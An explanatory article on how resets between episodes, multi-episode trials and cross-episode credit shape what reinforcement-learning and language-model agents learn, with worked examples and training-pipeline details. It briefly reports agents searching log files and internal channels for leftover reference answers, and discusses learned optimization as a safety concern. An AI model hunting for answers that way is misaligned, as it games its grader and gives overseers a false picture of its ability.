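# Single-episode resets and multi-episode trials in the training of language-model agents

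## Episodes, resets and trials

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives numerical rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more of them. AI developers use it to turn language models into agents, which work on a task over many steps, for instance by reading files, running commands and editing code until a bug is fixed. Usually the agent gets one run at a task, a grader scores the result, and the agent starts its next run with no record of the last. In meta-reinforcement learning, an older line of research, the agent attempts the same task several times in a row, keeps its memory between runs, and is rewarded for the series as a whole. Researchers designed this method to produce agents that can learn a task while working on it. How much of this ability can also develop through training on single runs depends on what is reset when a run ends.

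### Reinforcement learning in brief

At each step, an agent observes all or part of its environment's state and chooses an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and issues a reward. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Hoppmann and Scholz, 2026) uses a racing game as an example. The state includes the picture of the track and the car's speed, the actions are steering, speeding up and braking, and the reward is one at the finish line and zero everywhere else. Each race is an episode, which is one run from a starting state to an end, after which the environment returns to a starting state. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, in current systems a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The return is the total reward of an episode, usually with later rewards discounted, so that a reward after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^*t* for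 some γ between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.99, a finish at step 100 adds about 0.37 to the return and a finish at step 200 adds about 0.13, so an agent that maximizes its return learns to drive fast.

Policy-gradient methods train such a network by trial and error. The policy plays a batch of episodes, choosing its actions partly at random so that the episodes differ. The training algorithm compares each episode's return with a baseline, such as the batch average, and adjusts the network's weights (its numerical parameters) to make actions from better episodes more likely and actions from worse episodes less likely. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* point out that a single return is a noisy estimate of how good each action in the episode was. The same reward may also be credited to many earlier actions that had nothing to do with it. One common refinement credits each action only with the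 sum of the rewards that follow it, since no action can affect the past. If that sum stops at the end of the episode, an action gets no credit for anything it makes possible in the next one.

### What a reset clears

At the end of an episode, the environment, the agent's memory, or both can be reset. Resetting the environment returns it to a starting state, such as a car at the starting line or a code repository at the version with the bug. Resetting the memory clears it, so that nothing the agent saw or did in the episode affects what it does next. Neither reset changes the agent's weights, which change only when the training algorithm updates them.

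A language model's memory is its context, the text it processes as it produces its next words. For an agent, this text includes the instructions, the model's earlier reasoning and commands, and the output of its tools. Clearing the context leaves the model's weights unchanged but removes its memory of the earlier run. The training system still keeps an ordered record of the states, actions and rewards from each run, which NVIDIA's *Key Terminology*, a glossary for developers, calls a "rollout". The training algorithm computes its update from these records, so experience from one run can affect later runs through the weights even after the context is cleared. The effect is a small shift in probabilities, and the agent cannot look up what happened. A rollout may also contain many turns, which are exchanges between the model and a user or a tool. A new turn is not a new episode, because context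 and state persist across turns in NVIDIA's definition of multi-turn interaction.

The environment and the agent's memory can reset independently. When both reset, the agent faces the task as if for the first time. When only the environment resets, the agent starts over but remembers how the last run went. When neither resets, the agent continues from where its last attempt ended, which may mean working with half-edited code or a deleted file. When only the memory resets, the agent returns to the same environment without remembering its earlier work, as when a user opens a new session with a coding assistant and points it to the notes left by the old one.

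### Two loops of learning

In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent keeps its memory through at least some resets of the environment. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio et al., 2023) describes the method as two nested loops. The inner loop is a function *f*, with parameters θ, that adapts to one task by taking the data gathered so far on that task and producing a policy for it. The outer loop adjusts θ over many tasks so that the policies *f* produces earn high returns. The outer loop therefore learns *f*, which an engineer designs by hand in ordinary reinforcement learning.

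Hoppmann and Scholz's racing game becomes a problem of this kind once the slipperiness of the track varies. Training draws a track whose slipperiness the agent cannot see directly. Each such track is a task instance, meaning one problem with fixed rules and fixed hidden facts. The agent drives several races on it. After each race the car returns to the line, but the agent remembers how the car slid in the bends. Then training clears the memory, draws another track and starts again. Over thousands of tracks, the outer loop trains the agent in skills common to all of them, such as how to steer and when to brake. It also trains the agent to find out how slippery a new track is and drive accordingly.

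Many systems have no separate code for the inner loop. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) used a recurrent neural network, which carries a vector of activations, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. At every step the network received the current state, its last action, the last reward and a flag showing whether an episode had just ended. The hidden state persisted across episodes and reset only when a new task instance began. Training maximized the reward over the whole series of episodes. Duan and colleagues also tried clearing part of the hidden state after each episode, and found no improvement.

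Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, tested whether such a network keeps adapting when its weights are fixed. Their simplest task was a two-armed bandit, a choice between two levers that give rewards with different, unknown probabilities. They trained a network on 20,000 bandits with 100 pulls on each, set the learning rate to zero, and gave it 300 new ones. It lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed algorithms, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. These figures average the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they don't show typical performance. Without the previous reward as an input, the network performed at chance. The improvement on each new bandit must therefore have come from the network's activations, using information about past rewards.

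In the simulations of *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*, the weights stayed fixed within each session of 500 choices and changed only between sessions. Under these conditions, a network cannot use weight changes to learn from one choice to the next, which is one reason training favours networks that learn through their activity instead. Inner learning is this kind of adaptation to a particular task instance, with the weights unchanged.

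### "Trial" and "episode" change places

These papers use "trial" and "episode" in conflicting ways. Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes on one task instance, and Beck and colleagues do the same, with "lifetime" as an alternative to "trial". Wang and colleagues define an episode as all of the agent's time on one task instance, and trials as the rounds within it. Both Duan's and Wang's groups experimented with bandits of 100 pulls, which are trials of 100 episodes in Duan's terms and episodes of 100 trials in Wang's.

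In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) used the terms as Wang and colleagues do. The team trained an agent in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects touch. Each "trial" lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, and an "episode" consists of one to six trials during training. The environment resets after every trial, but the agent's memory resets only after the episode. In a footnote, the team acknowledges that this reverses the convention of Duan and colleagues and explains that "trial" matches the word's use in research on human behaviour, where a trial is typically one round of an experiment. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) leaves the matter open, with each task modelled "as an episode (or set of episodes)".

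| Source | One run or round | The series on one task instance | The agent's memory starts afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial | with each new trial |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime | with each new trial |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode | with each new episode |
| Adaptive Agents Team | trial | episode | with each new episode |

From here on, these terms have the meanings Duan and colleagues gave them. An episode is a single run, and a trial is a series of episodes on the same task instance, with the agent's memory kept between them. An attempt is one try at the task, whether it takes up a whole episode or shares one with other tries.

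### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Much of it assumes that training fixes a model's abilities and tendencies, so that people can examine them before release. This assumption holds less well for a model that contains its own learning algorithm, because the model's behaviour can change after release without any change to its weights. Nobody wrote that algorithm or chose its objective. Researchers call the general phenomenon learned optimization, or mesa-optimization, and they worry most about inner algorithms that search or plan towards a goal different from the one in training.

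Conjecture's *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization* (2023), a post from an AI safety company, sets out four conditions under which an agent comes to contain a reinforcement learning algorithm:

- The agent's observations correlate with reward, so it can learn to recognize when it is getting closer to a valuable state.
- Its observations correlate with its past actions, so it can learn to judge whether those actions brought it closer.
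- It has a memory that persists through time, in which such judgements can accumulate.
- It trains on a distribution of tasks. With only one fixed task, a memorized sequence of actions would serve just as well.

The post's larger claim is that ordinary reinforcement learning already meets these conditions, which would blur its boundary with meta-reinforcement learning.

A similar list had caused an argument three years earlier on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a set of notes on an interview with a DeepMind neuroscientist, named three conditions: a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar inputs. Its author found the result alarming. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that it was "extremely basic RL theory". When an agent cannot see which lever pays best,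 the best policy has to depend on what the levers have paid so far, and one should expect training to find something close to that policy. Shah accepted that this is learning and that it takes place in the activations, but denied that good performance on bandits shows whether a network performs a search inside. That seems right, so the experiment of Wang and colleagues is good evidence of adaptation with frozen weights but almost no evidence of planning.

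Conjecture concedes part of this. The post treats inner reinforcement learning as harmless in itself, and offers only what it calls weak indications that larger agents of this kind will learn to plan. Under the Alignment Forum copy of *Why almost every RL agent does learned optimization*, one commenter guessed that dangerous systems would need a planning procedure that people had deliberately built in, and that any planning that arose by itself would be too weak to matter. The post's author tentatively leaned the other way, because a learned planner might outperform a hand-written one. A more modest concern does not depend on planning. Another commenter observed, in the discussion of the Botvinick notes, that the ability to learn while running may undermine a safety case that rests on a system's being unable to do something.

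Resetting the memory after every episode interferes with Conjecture's conditions because the agent can't carry what it learns from reward and its past actions into the next episode. For example, an agent that repairs code edits a file, runs the tests it can see, reads the failures and edits again. During the episode, all four conditions hold: the test output correlates with the eventual reward, the agent's commands appear in the context beside their results, the context persists, and the training set contains many repositories. The agent then submits its work, and a grader runs a hidden set of tests. The result is the observation most closely tied to reward, but it arrives after the agent's last action. If the context is then erased, no later action can depend on that result, so training gives the model no practice in using it. Training also doesn't reward the model for using one episode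 to gather information for the next. The distribution of tasks is as broad as before, and memory still works within each episode.

An agent might compensate for a cleared memory by leaving notes in its environment. Conjecture cites work in which agents with no internal memory learned to use their surroundings this way, though its post adds that such external memories are harder to learn. Fully resetting the environment also removes the notes.

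An agent may not need separate episodes to learn from its attempts. Beck and colleagues point out that a whole trial can be described as a single episode in a larger environment. The hidden part of that environment's state records which task instance the agent is facing, and the end of one run leads straight to the start of the next. A developer could build something close to this for a language model by letting the agent submit a solution, see the verdict and submit again, with everything still in context. These retries keep the memory, but the environment may not return to its starting state between them, the verdict may be missing or vague, and the reward may count only the last submission. It is unclear whether retries can replace a trial under those conditions.

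## How a multi-episode trial rewards exploration

An agent explores when it gives up an immediate reward to take an action that will give it information. Retries can replace a trial only if they give the agent as much reason to explore. In a trial, that reason comes from how training adds up reward. RL², the method of Duan and colleagues, is a simple example.

### RL² step by step

1. Training draws a task instance, for example one maze with its target in one place, and sets the network's hidden state to a blank initial value.
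2. The agent plays *n* episodes on it. At each step, the network takes in the state, the last action and its reward, and a termination flag, which is 1 if that action ended an episode and 0 otherwise. It then updates its hidden state and gives each possible next action a probability.
3. Between episodes, only the environment resets. After the last one, training clears the hidden state and draws a new task instance.
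4. From a batch of such trials, a policy-gradient algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total reward per trial.

The flag distinguishes a reset from an ordinary move, which matters when the agent suddenly finds itself back at the start. For the last step, Duan and colleagues used an existing reinforcement learning algorithm without changing it. RL² differs from ordinary training in how long the memory lasts and in which rewards the algorithm adds up. If an episode lasts *T* steps and *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, the two objectives are:

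- Single episode: maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, with *t* running from 0 to *T*.
- Trial: maximize the expected value of Σ γᵗ*r*ₜ, with *t* running from 0 to *nT*, averaged over task instances.

Under the trial objective, an action can also get credit for rewards in later episodes, which is called cross-episode credit. For example, an action in the first episode can get credit for a success in the third.

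### A sure reward or a closed box

A small example shows how much difference it can make to sum rewards over a whole trial. In each episode, an agent either takes a sure reward of 0.3 or opens one of four boxes. One box holds a reward of 1 and the others are empty. Either choice ends the episode, and the environment then closes the boxes and refills the winning one. The winning box stays the same throughout a trial but is chosen at random for each new trial.

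In a single episode, opening a box is worth 1/4 × 1 = 0.25 on average, so the best policy takes the sure 0.3. Now suppose a trial has three episodes and the agent remembers which boxes it has opened. It can open a new box each episode until it finds the reward, then return to that box. In the second episode, it has a 1/4 chance of already knowing the right box, and otherwise a 1/3 chance of finding it among the remaining three, so its expected reward is 1/4 + 3/4 × 1/3 = 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.75 for the third episode.

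| Policy | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure reward | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Open boxes and remember | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Opening a box lowers the agent's reward by 0.05 in the first episode and raises it by a total of 0.65 over the next two. Both objectives include the initial loss, but only the trial objective includes the later gain.

The agent needs both memory and cross-episode credit here. Without memory, every opening is a blind guess, so three of them are worth 0.75, less than taking the sure reward three times. With memory but with each episode scored separately, the agent compares 0.25 with 0.3, takes the sure reward, learns nothing about the boxes and faces the same comparison next time. It might still learn to use information it found by chance. Early in training, when it acts partly at random, it will sometimes open a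 box. If the box is full, returning to it yields 1. If it is empty, opening another has a 1/3 chance of success, which is slightly better than 0.3. Training would therefore reward the right response to an opened box in the next episode, but it would never reward opening the first one.

Discounting weakens the incentive to explore. If rewards are multiplied by a factor *g* for each episode that passes, opening boxes beats the sure reward when 0.25 + 0.5*g* + 0.75*g*² is greater than 0.3(1 + *g* + *g*²), which holds once *g* exceeds about 0.18. At *g* = 0, only the first episode counts, so the sure reward is better. Algorithms usually discount per step, so *g* shrinks as episodes get longer. Duan and colleagues used a discount of 0.99 per step in their mazes. At that rate, *g* is about 0.61 for an episode of 50 steps, 0.18 at around 170 steps, and only 0.08 at 250 steps, the longest episode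 they allowed in training. Three long episodes might therefore give the agent less reason to explore than three short ones, even with the same memory and task.

### What RL² learned in mazes

Duan and colleagues tested whether an agent would learn this kind of behaviour from images. The agent had to find a target in a randomly generated maze. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the target, lost 0.001 for hitting a wall and lost 0.04 at every step. Taking 25 steps cancels the reward for reaching the target, so the agent had a strong reason to keep its paths short. Each trial had two episodes in the same maze, with the target in the same place. The best strategy is to search efficiently in the first episode and go directly to the target in the second.

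On 1,000 new 5-by-5 mazes, the size used in training, the agent's successful paths averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second. In 91.7% of the mazes, the second path was no longer than the first. The improvement partly carried over to 9-by-9 mazes, a size the agent had never seen in training. The average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8, and the second path was no longer than the first in 71.4% of cases. The agent nearly always reached the target in both episodes, so the improvement was in path length. This is good evidence that the agent kept information from the first episode after the reset, because an agent that remembered nothing would have to search again, and its two averages should be about equal.

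These figures, however, come from the best of several training runs, and performance varied greatly with the network's initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and went on searching in the second episode. When Duan and colleagues let it continue for five episodes, it didn't improve further, and its paths in the small mazes grew slightly longer, to between 42.6 and 43.9 steps.

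More exploration is worthwhile in a longer trial, because the agent has more time to use what it learns. Duan and colleagues compared RL² with hand-designed algorithms on randomly generated decision problems with ten states and five actions. On average, RL² earned more reward than the best of these algorithms in trials of 10 episodes (156.2 against 150.2), but less in trials of 100 episodes (1,913.7 against 1,973.9). They suggest that RL² does well in short trials because it learns to stop exploring sooner. Ten episodes are too few to estimate all the unknown quantities in such a problem, so an algorithm that keeps trying loses reward.

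Duan and colleagues attribute RL²'s weaker performance in long trials to the outer loop, and an experiment on bandits supports them. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, RL² earned 438.9, while the Gittins index, a near-optimal method here, earned 463.7. They then trained the same kind of network to imitate the choices of the Gittins index, and it matched the index's performance. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reinforcement learning had found, which suggests that training may fail to discover good exploration even when the objective favours it.

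### Leaving the first episodes unscored

Beck and colleagues illustrate one reason for such failures with a robot cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The robot can learn to cook only after it has found the ingredients, but searching for them earns no reward until it can cook them. An agent that starts with neither skill may therefore take a very long time to acquire both. A small reward nearby makes this worse, because the agent can learn to collect it and stop exploring.

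Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, saw this happen with RL². They built Krazy World, a grid game with eight types of tile. Goal tiles give a reward of 1 and let the agent carry on, death tiles end the episode, ice tiles make the agent slide, and others block its way, open locks or restore its energy. The tile colours and the effects of the controls can change from one task instance to the next, so the agent, which sees only the squares around it, has to work out the rules each time. The RL² agents they watched would reach one goal and then stop exploring.

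E-RL², a variant of RL², divides the trial into exploratory episodes followed by scored ones. During the exploratory episodes, the network still receives the rewards as input, so it can learn which tiles are good, but the algorithm sets those rewards to zero when it computes the weight update. An action at step *i* then gets credit for Σ γʲ*r*ⱼχⱼ over all steps *j* from *i* to the end of the trial, where χⱼ is 0 in an exploratory episode and 1 in a scored one. An action in an exploratory episode therefore gains credit only by helping the agent earn more reward in the scored episodes.

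In the box example, if the first episode is unscored, the agent gives up no reward that counts by opening a box there, so opening a box first is the best choice for any *g* above zero. Leaving the first episode unscored can also make exploration the best choice when it would not be if every episode counted. Suppose the sure reward is 0.6 instead of 0.3 and there is no discount. If all three episodes count, the agent should never open a box. It earns 1.8 from the sure reward, but only 1.65 on average if it opens one box and goes back to the sure reward after a failure. If the first episode doesn't count, opening a box first earns an average of 1.4 over the remaining two episodes, against 1.2 for ignoring the boxes. E-RL² would therefore train the agent to explore, and a user who cared about all three episodes would lose 0.15 on average.

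Beck and colleagues treat whether to count early rewards as a choice that depends on the application. Their general objective leaves out the reward from the first *K* episodes of a trial, where *K* is called the shot. RL² corresponds to *K* = 0. A larger *K* suits a robot that practises in a simulator, but one that learns in a customer's kitchen may do real damage during those episodes that the objective ignores. Zeroing the early rewards also gives the training algorithm fewer rewards to learn from. Beck and colleagues think it can still help when a quick, frequent reward would otherwise keep the agent from looking for a better one.

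Stadie and colleagues found that E-RL² had the best final score in Krazy World, while RL² scored poorly by comparison and varied a great deal. In separate 20-by-20 mazes, E-RL² solved many and RL² solved them only sporadically. But the evaluation favoured E-RL², because it used an objective that only E-RL² had trained for. Each agent had three exploratory episodes on a new task instance, and only its performance on the fourth and fifth was measured. An RL² agent might reasonably give up some reward in the last two episodes to earn more in the first three. That probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since an agent that stops at one goal would miss the others in every episode, which would also lower its total for the trial.

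A second comparison in the same paper better isolates the effect of cross-episode credit. It uses MAML, which stores what the agent learns about a task instance in the network's weights. In its simplest form, the agent plays an episode, updates its weights with one policy-gradient step, and plays again. The outer loop trains the initial weights so that this one step leads to a high return. The original version of MAML treats the first episode's data as fixed, so the actions that produced the data get no credit for improving the update. Stadie and colleagues derived the missing term, which credits actions in the first episode with the return after the update, and called the result E-MAML.

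In Krazy World, MAML and E-MAML ended with similar scores, but MAML took much longer to reach them. E-MAML solved some of the mazes, while MAML typically learned only to avoid the walls. This suggests that cross-episode credit can speed up learning and sometimes determines whether the agent solves a task. Stadie and colleagues had expected the extra term to make the agent explore more, and E-MAML did check the most tile types in Krazy World, but they leave open whether exploration explains the term's effect. However, Beck and colleagues note that implementations often omit terms of this kind, and that the noise these terms add to the gradient can do more harm than the bias from leaving them out.

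### Adapting within an episode and across episodes

A trial in meta-reinforcement learning can also have just one episode, unlike the trials described so far. Beck and colleagues write that a trial "can consist of multiple episodes" and that fast adaptation takes "a few timesteps or episodes". Their objective still makes sense with one episode and no unscored period. In the racing game, the agent could discover in the first bend that the track is slippery and take the remaining bends more slowly. If training covers many tracks and rewards only a single race on each, this adaptation raises the return, so training can produce it.

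An agent can adapt this quickly only if its policy can change after any step. A recurrent network like the one in RL² updates its hidden state at every step, and Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot that touches a hot stove once and never again. MAML needs whole episodes to compute an update, so a robot using it might touch the stove several times before its policy changes.

The usual names for these settings can obscure the difference:

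- **Zero-shot** means that *K* is 0, so reward counts from the first step. The agent may still learn a great deal during the episode. Hoppmann and Scholz use the term for learning without any task-specific fine-tuning, and Beck and colleagues also apply it to policies that make no use of data from the new task. A "zero-shot" result can therefore involve plenty of adaptation or none.
- **Few-shot** adaptation takes place within a handful of episodes. Beck and colleagues place RL² here because its trials are short, although its *K* is 0.
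- **Many-shot** adaptation takes hundreds of episodes or more. It suits tasks so unlike those in training that the agent can't hope to master them in a few episodes.

Only a later episode can reward exploration that is fatal, irreversible or takes up the whole of the current episode. A step onto a death tile in Krazy World ends the episode, so the agent can use what it has learned about that colour only after a reset. Opening one of the boxes also uses up the episode. A single episode can reward exploration if the agent survives it and has enough time left to use the result. On the racetrack, for example, the agent can use what it learns at the first bend later in the same race.

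*METTA* (Najar, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) uses separate memories for these two kinds of adaptation. Within an episode, the agent uses a small model whose weights change at every step as it learns to predict one transformed version of its input from another. These weights act as a hidden state and return to their initial values when a new episode begins. Before the reset, the agent saves a summary of the episode. In later episodes, it compares its current situation with the saved summaries and retrieves what seems relevant. This reduces the computation needed for long trials, because the agent can consult one summary per past episode instead of every past step.

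Najar and colleagues also switched off the step-by-step updates while keeping the summaries, and tested this on a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a hidden goal. In the first episode, when there were no earlier summaries to use, the full agent succeeded far more often than the agent without the updates. The agent without the updates started low and improved from episode to episode, but was still behind after 25 episodes. Where the goal was visible and the agent only had to recognize the type of task, the updates made little difference.

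In a maze where only the target gave a reward, Najar and colleagues measured how much of the same ground each agent covered in consecutive episodes, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. METTA scored 0.79. TrMRL, an older agent, scored 1.00, so it was retracing its own path even though it had trained on trials and could look back over its recent steps. TrMRL is hard to scale to such long trials, and they measured both agents after a short training budget, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap.

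## What is reset between episodes when language-model agents are trained

Agentic reinforcement learning, the standard method for training language-model agents, scores each episode separately and then clears both the environment and the agent's context. These agents are rarely trained on trials of several episodes. In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on trials of three episodes. They believed they were the first to use meta-reinforcement learning for such agents.

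### One training step

Software repair is a common training task. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) describe a complete pipeline for it in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available language model, on bug reports from Python projects. Each task consists of a report, a copy of the project's code from before the fix, and tests that a correct fix must pass.

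A training step begins with a draw of tasks, 300 of them in the first stage of training. The model works on each task ten times in parallel. Each of these rollouts has its own sandbox, an isolated computing environment that starts from the same copy of the code. At first the context holds only the instructions and the bug report. The model writes some reasoning and a command, the sandbox runs the command, and the output joins the context before the model writes its next command. The model's choice at step *t* therefore depends on the history

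*h*ₜ = (*o*₀, *a*₀, *o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ),

where *o*₀ is the bug report, each *a* is a command and each later *o* is the output of one. Nothing in this history comes from the other nine rollouts or from an earlier episode. The episode ends when the model issues a "submit" command or reaches the limit on turns. A grader then runs the tests on the finished code, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.

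To turn these rewards into a weight update, Golubev and colleagues use a variant of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If *R*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, *R̄* is the group's average and σ is its standard deviation, the rollout's advantage is

*Â*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − *R̄*) / (σ + δ),

where δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes a rollout's actions more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a group has four rollouts and only one succeeds. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

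| Rollout | What happened | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Found the bug in the date parser and fixed it | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| B | Edited the wrong file | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| C | Found the bug, but the fix broke another feature | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| D | Ran out of turns | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

Every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model wrote in rollout A gets the same advantage of 1.73, so training reinforces A's wasted commands along with its useful ones. Training also discourages everything the model did in C, including the search that located the bug. If all four rollouts had earned the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

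The rollouts in a group all contribute to the weight update, but none can use what another has found. Even if A finishes first and finds the bug in the date parser, B can't learn this from A. In the example of the sure reward and the four boxes, four parallel rollouts might open all four boxes between them. One would find the reward, but none could go back for it in a later attempt. The update would make the model slightly more likely to open the box that held the reward, which doesn't help on the next task instance, where the reward may be in any of the four.

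### What the next episode inherits

After training on these rollouts, only the weights carry anything over to later episodes. The model may now be slightly more likely to search for the function named in an error message, or to run the tests before submitting. It no longer has its record of this instance, such as where the bug was, which fixes failed and which packages it had to install.

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that creates sandboxes for agent training at Amazon. The agent works in one sandbox, where its files and running processes persist between commands. The training system then copies the agent's changes into a second sandbox, runs the tests there and releases both. Amazon can reuse the test sandboxes, but restoring the code with the version-control tool git does not undo every change. Before each reuse, the service therefore also checks installed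 packages, system and home directories, environment settings, the time zone and running processes against a record of their original state. It restores whatever has changed or deletes the sandbox.

DeepSeek uses agents to build many of the environments in which other agents train. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* that the company removes leftover data from an environment before training begins, so that the builder's reference answers don't remain. The precaution seems justified, since they also found agents searching log files and internal communication channels for leftover answers.

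A weight update doesn't have to coincide with a reset. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) describes a system that can load new weights into a model in the middle of a rollout. The updated model then continues with the same context and sandbox. DeepSeek can pause a sandbox when the training job loses its processors and resume it later. In both cases the episode continues, because neither the environment nor the agent's memory has reset.

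The model may also be given a task again after its weights have changed. Golubev and colleagues began their second stage by filtering the 7,249 tasks from the first. They removed tasks the model had never solved and those on which it had reached a success rate of two thirds, which left 2,028. The model therefore worked on some of the same bugs again, but its earlier and later attempts did not form a trial. Each attempt began with only the instructions and the bug report in context. The weights had changed in the meantime, but mostly in response to other tasks, and no reward from the later attempts counted towards actions in the earlier ones.

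Standard agentic training doesn't reward the model for producing a useful update, whereas MAML trains the starting weights so that an update on one task instance will improve performance. Training on the same bug many times might eventually store its solution in the weights, but that would not help a user whose project the model has never seen. Cursor avoids this kind of memorization by never training on the same prompt twice.

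### What developers disclose

Published limits on episode length vary widely. Golubev and colleagues allowed 40 turns and about 65,000 tokens of context in the first stage, then 80 turns and about 131,000 tokens in the second. *Li²SAO* (2026), a paper on training algorithms, used up to 300 turns in its software experiments, with an hour for each rollout and a context of 128,000 tokens. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), a set of open recipes for training agents, has no turn limit but stops the agent after 30 minutes with a reward of zero. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026), which tests a lighter kind of sandbox, gives the agent only five minutes.

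The larger developers disclose less about these limits. Cursor's report describes tasks that may take hundreds of tool calls, but its main text doesn't give the number of rollouts per group or a maximum number of turns. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a Zhipu AI model, gives a group size of 32 for training on reasoning problems. Its account of agentic training gives the number of rollouts per problem only as *K* and doesn't include a turn limit.

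| Source | Limit on one episode | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Golubev and colleagues | 40 turns, later 80 | one sandbox per rollout |
| *Li²SAO* | 300 turns or 60 minutes | one sandbox per rollout |
| *OpenThoughts-Agent* | 30 minutes | one sandbox per rollout |
| *SWE-MiniSandbox* | 5 minutes | one sandbox per rollout |
| Cursor | not stated in the main text | one virtual machine per environment |
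| *GLM-5* | not stated for agentic training | more than 10,000 software environments |

The same basic design appears outside software repair. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates websites, desktop programs and phones. Its context also grows by one observation per turn, and concurrent rollouts have isolated environments. None of these designs carries memory from one episode into a second, but developers who publish no account of their training may use other designs.

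The rewards also affect how much an agent will explore within an episode. Golubev and colleagues subtract a penalty that starts after the tenth turn and grows steadily to 1 at the turn limit. In the first stage, a correct fix earned 1 if it took ten turns, 0.5 if it took 25 and nothing if it took 40. Cursor rewards code quality as well as correctness, and also penalizes length, with each extra step adding a smaller penalty as the rollout gets longer. Such penalties save computing time, but they also discourage the agent from using turns to gather information or try again.

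### Why single episodes suit developers

Golubev and colleagues do not argue for single episodes over trials, so the reasons for the choice have to be inferred from the constraints that they and others describe. One reason is that independent rollouts can run at the same time. *SWE-MiniSandbox* ran 128 sandboxes in parallel, with eight rollouts for each of 16 tasks, and a single job at DeepSeek may request up to 32,000 sandboxes. The episodes of a trial have to run one after another, which lengthens training. Generating rollouts is already the slow part. In one experiment in *PEARL* (2026), a paper on speeding up such training, generation took 81.8% of the running time, even with four times as many processors as the weight updates.

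GRPO is also easier to apply when every rollout starts from the same point. In a multi-episode trial, two agents may begin their second episode with different memories, so the difference between their rewards may reflect luck in the first episode. A developer can compare whole trials instead, as Jiang and colleagues do, but the same number of episodes then gives fewer comparisons. They used groups of eight trials with three episodes each, whereas their ordinary training used groups of 24 independent rollouts.

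Context length also limits how much an agent can keep from earlier episodes. Three episodes of 131,000 tokens would fill 393,000 tokens if kept in full, while *GLM-5* gives a maximum context of 202,752 tokens during the fine-tuning stage before reinforcement learning. Very long contexts may also make agents less accurate. *GLM-5* reports that its search agent's accuracy fell substantially beyond about 100,000 tokens.

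Longer rollouts make it harder to tell which actions contributed to the outcome. Golubev and colleagues call this a fundamental challenge even for single episodes, because the algorithm applies one success signal to thousands of tokens. They suggest intermediate rewards, such as for passing some of the tests, or a second network that estimates the value of each step. Spreading one score over several episodes would make the signal noisier.

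Single-episode training also matches how developers usually report results. Golubev and colleagues' final model solved an average of 39.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, with one attempt at each. It solved 58.4% in at least one of ten independent attempts, a measure known as pass@10. Rewarding each episode on its own trains the model directly for single-attempt success. It doesn't train the model to use a failed attempt to improve the next one, and neither figure measures that ability.

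Returning a sandbox to its starting state is probably not a serious obstacle. DeepSeek's platform can save the state of a sandbox and restore it as a new one, and Cursor's can copy a running environment, including its memory. Developers could therefore restart an agent on the same bug as often as they liked, but they would have to change how they handle context and reward and accept a longer running time.

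### Summaries inside a long episode

An episode can outgrow the model's context. *ReSum* (2025) lets a web-search agent replace its history with a summary and continue the same search instead of stopping when its context is full. Summarizing postpones the reset of environment and memory until the episode eventually ends. It also partly resets the memory, because the agent loses whatever the summary leaves out, but it leaves the environment unchanged.

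In *FrogNano* (2026), which describes a small coding agent, the model that is solving the task also writes the summary. It is instructed to include the task and its constraints, findings and decisions, changed files, test results, unresolved issues and next steps. A summary can also mislead the agent, as in an example from *CompactionRL* (2026) involving a model that had not trained on summarizing. Its summary presented an old database failure as current, although a later test had succeeded. The agent kept trying to fix a problem that no longer existed, and failed the task.

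Training can reward good summaries. In Cursor's system, a rollout may consist of several stretches of work joined by summaries the model writes, and the final reward applies to everything the model wrote, including the summaries. If a summary leaves out something essential and the task fails, training makes that kind of summary less likely. *ECHO* (2026) also treats these stretches as parts of one rollout with a single advantage. An action can therefore get credit for a success that comes after the agent's context has been cleared, provided the summary preserved what mattered. This resembles cross-episode credit, but the agent continues without the environment being reset and without having seen a final score.

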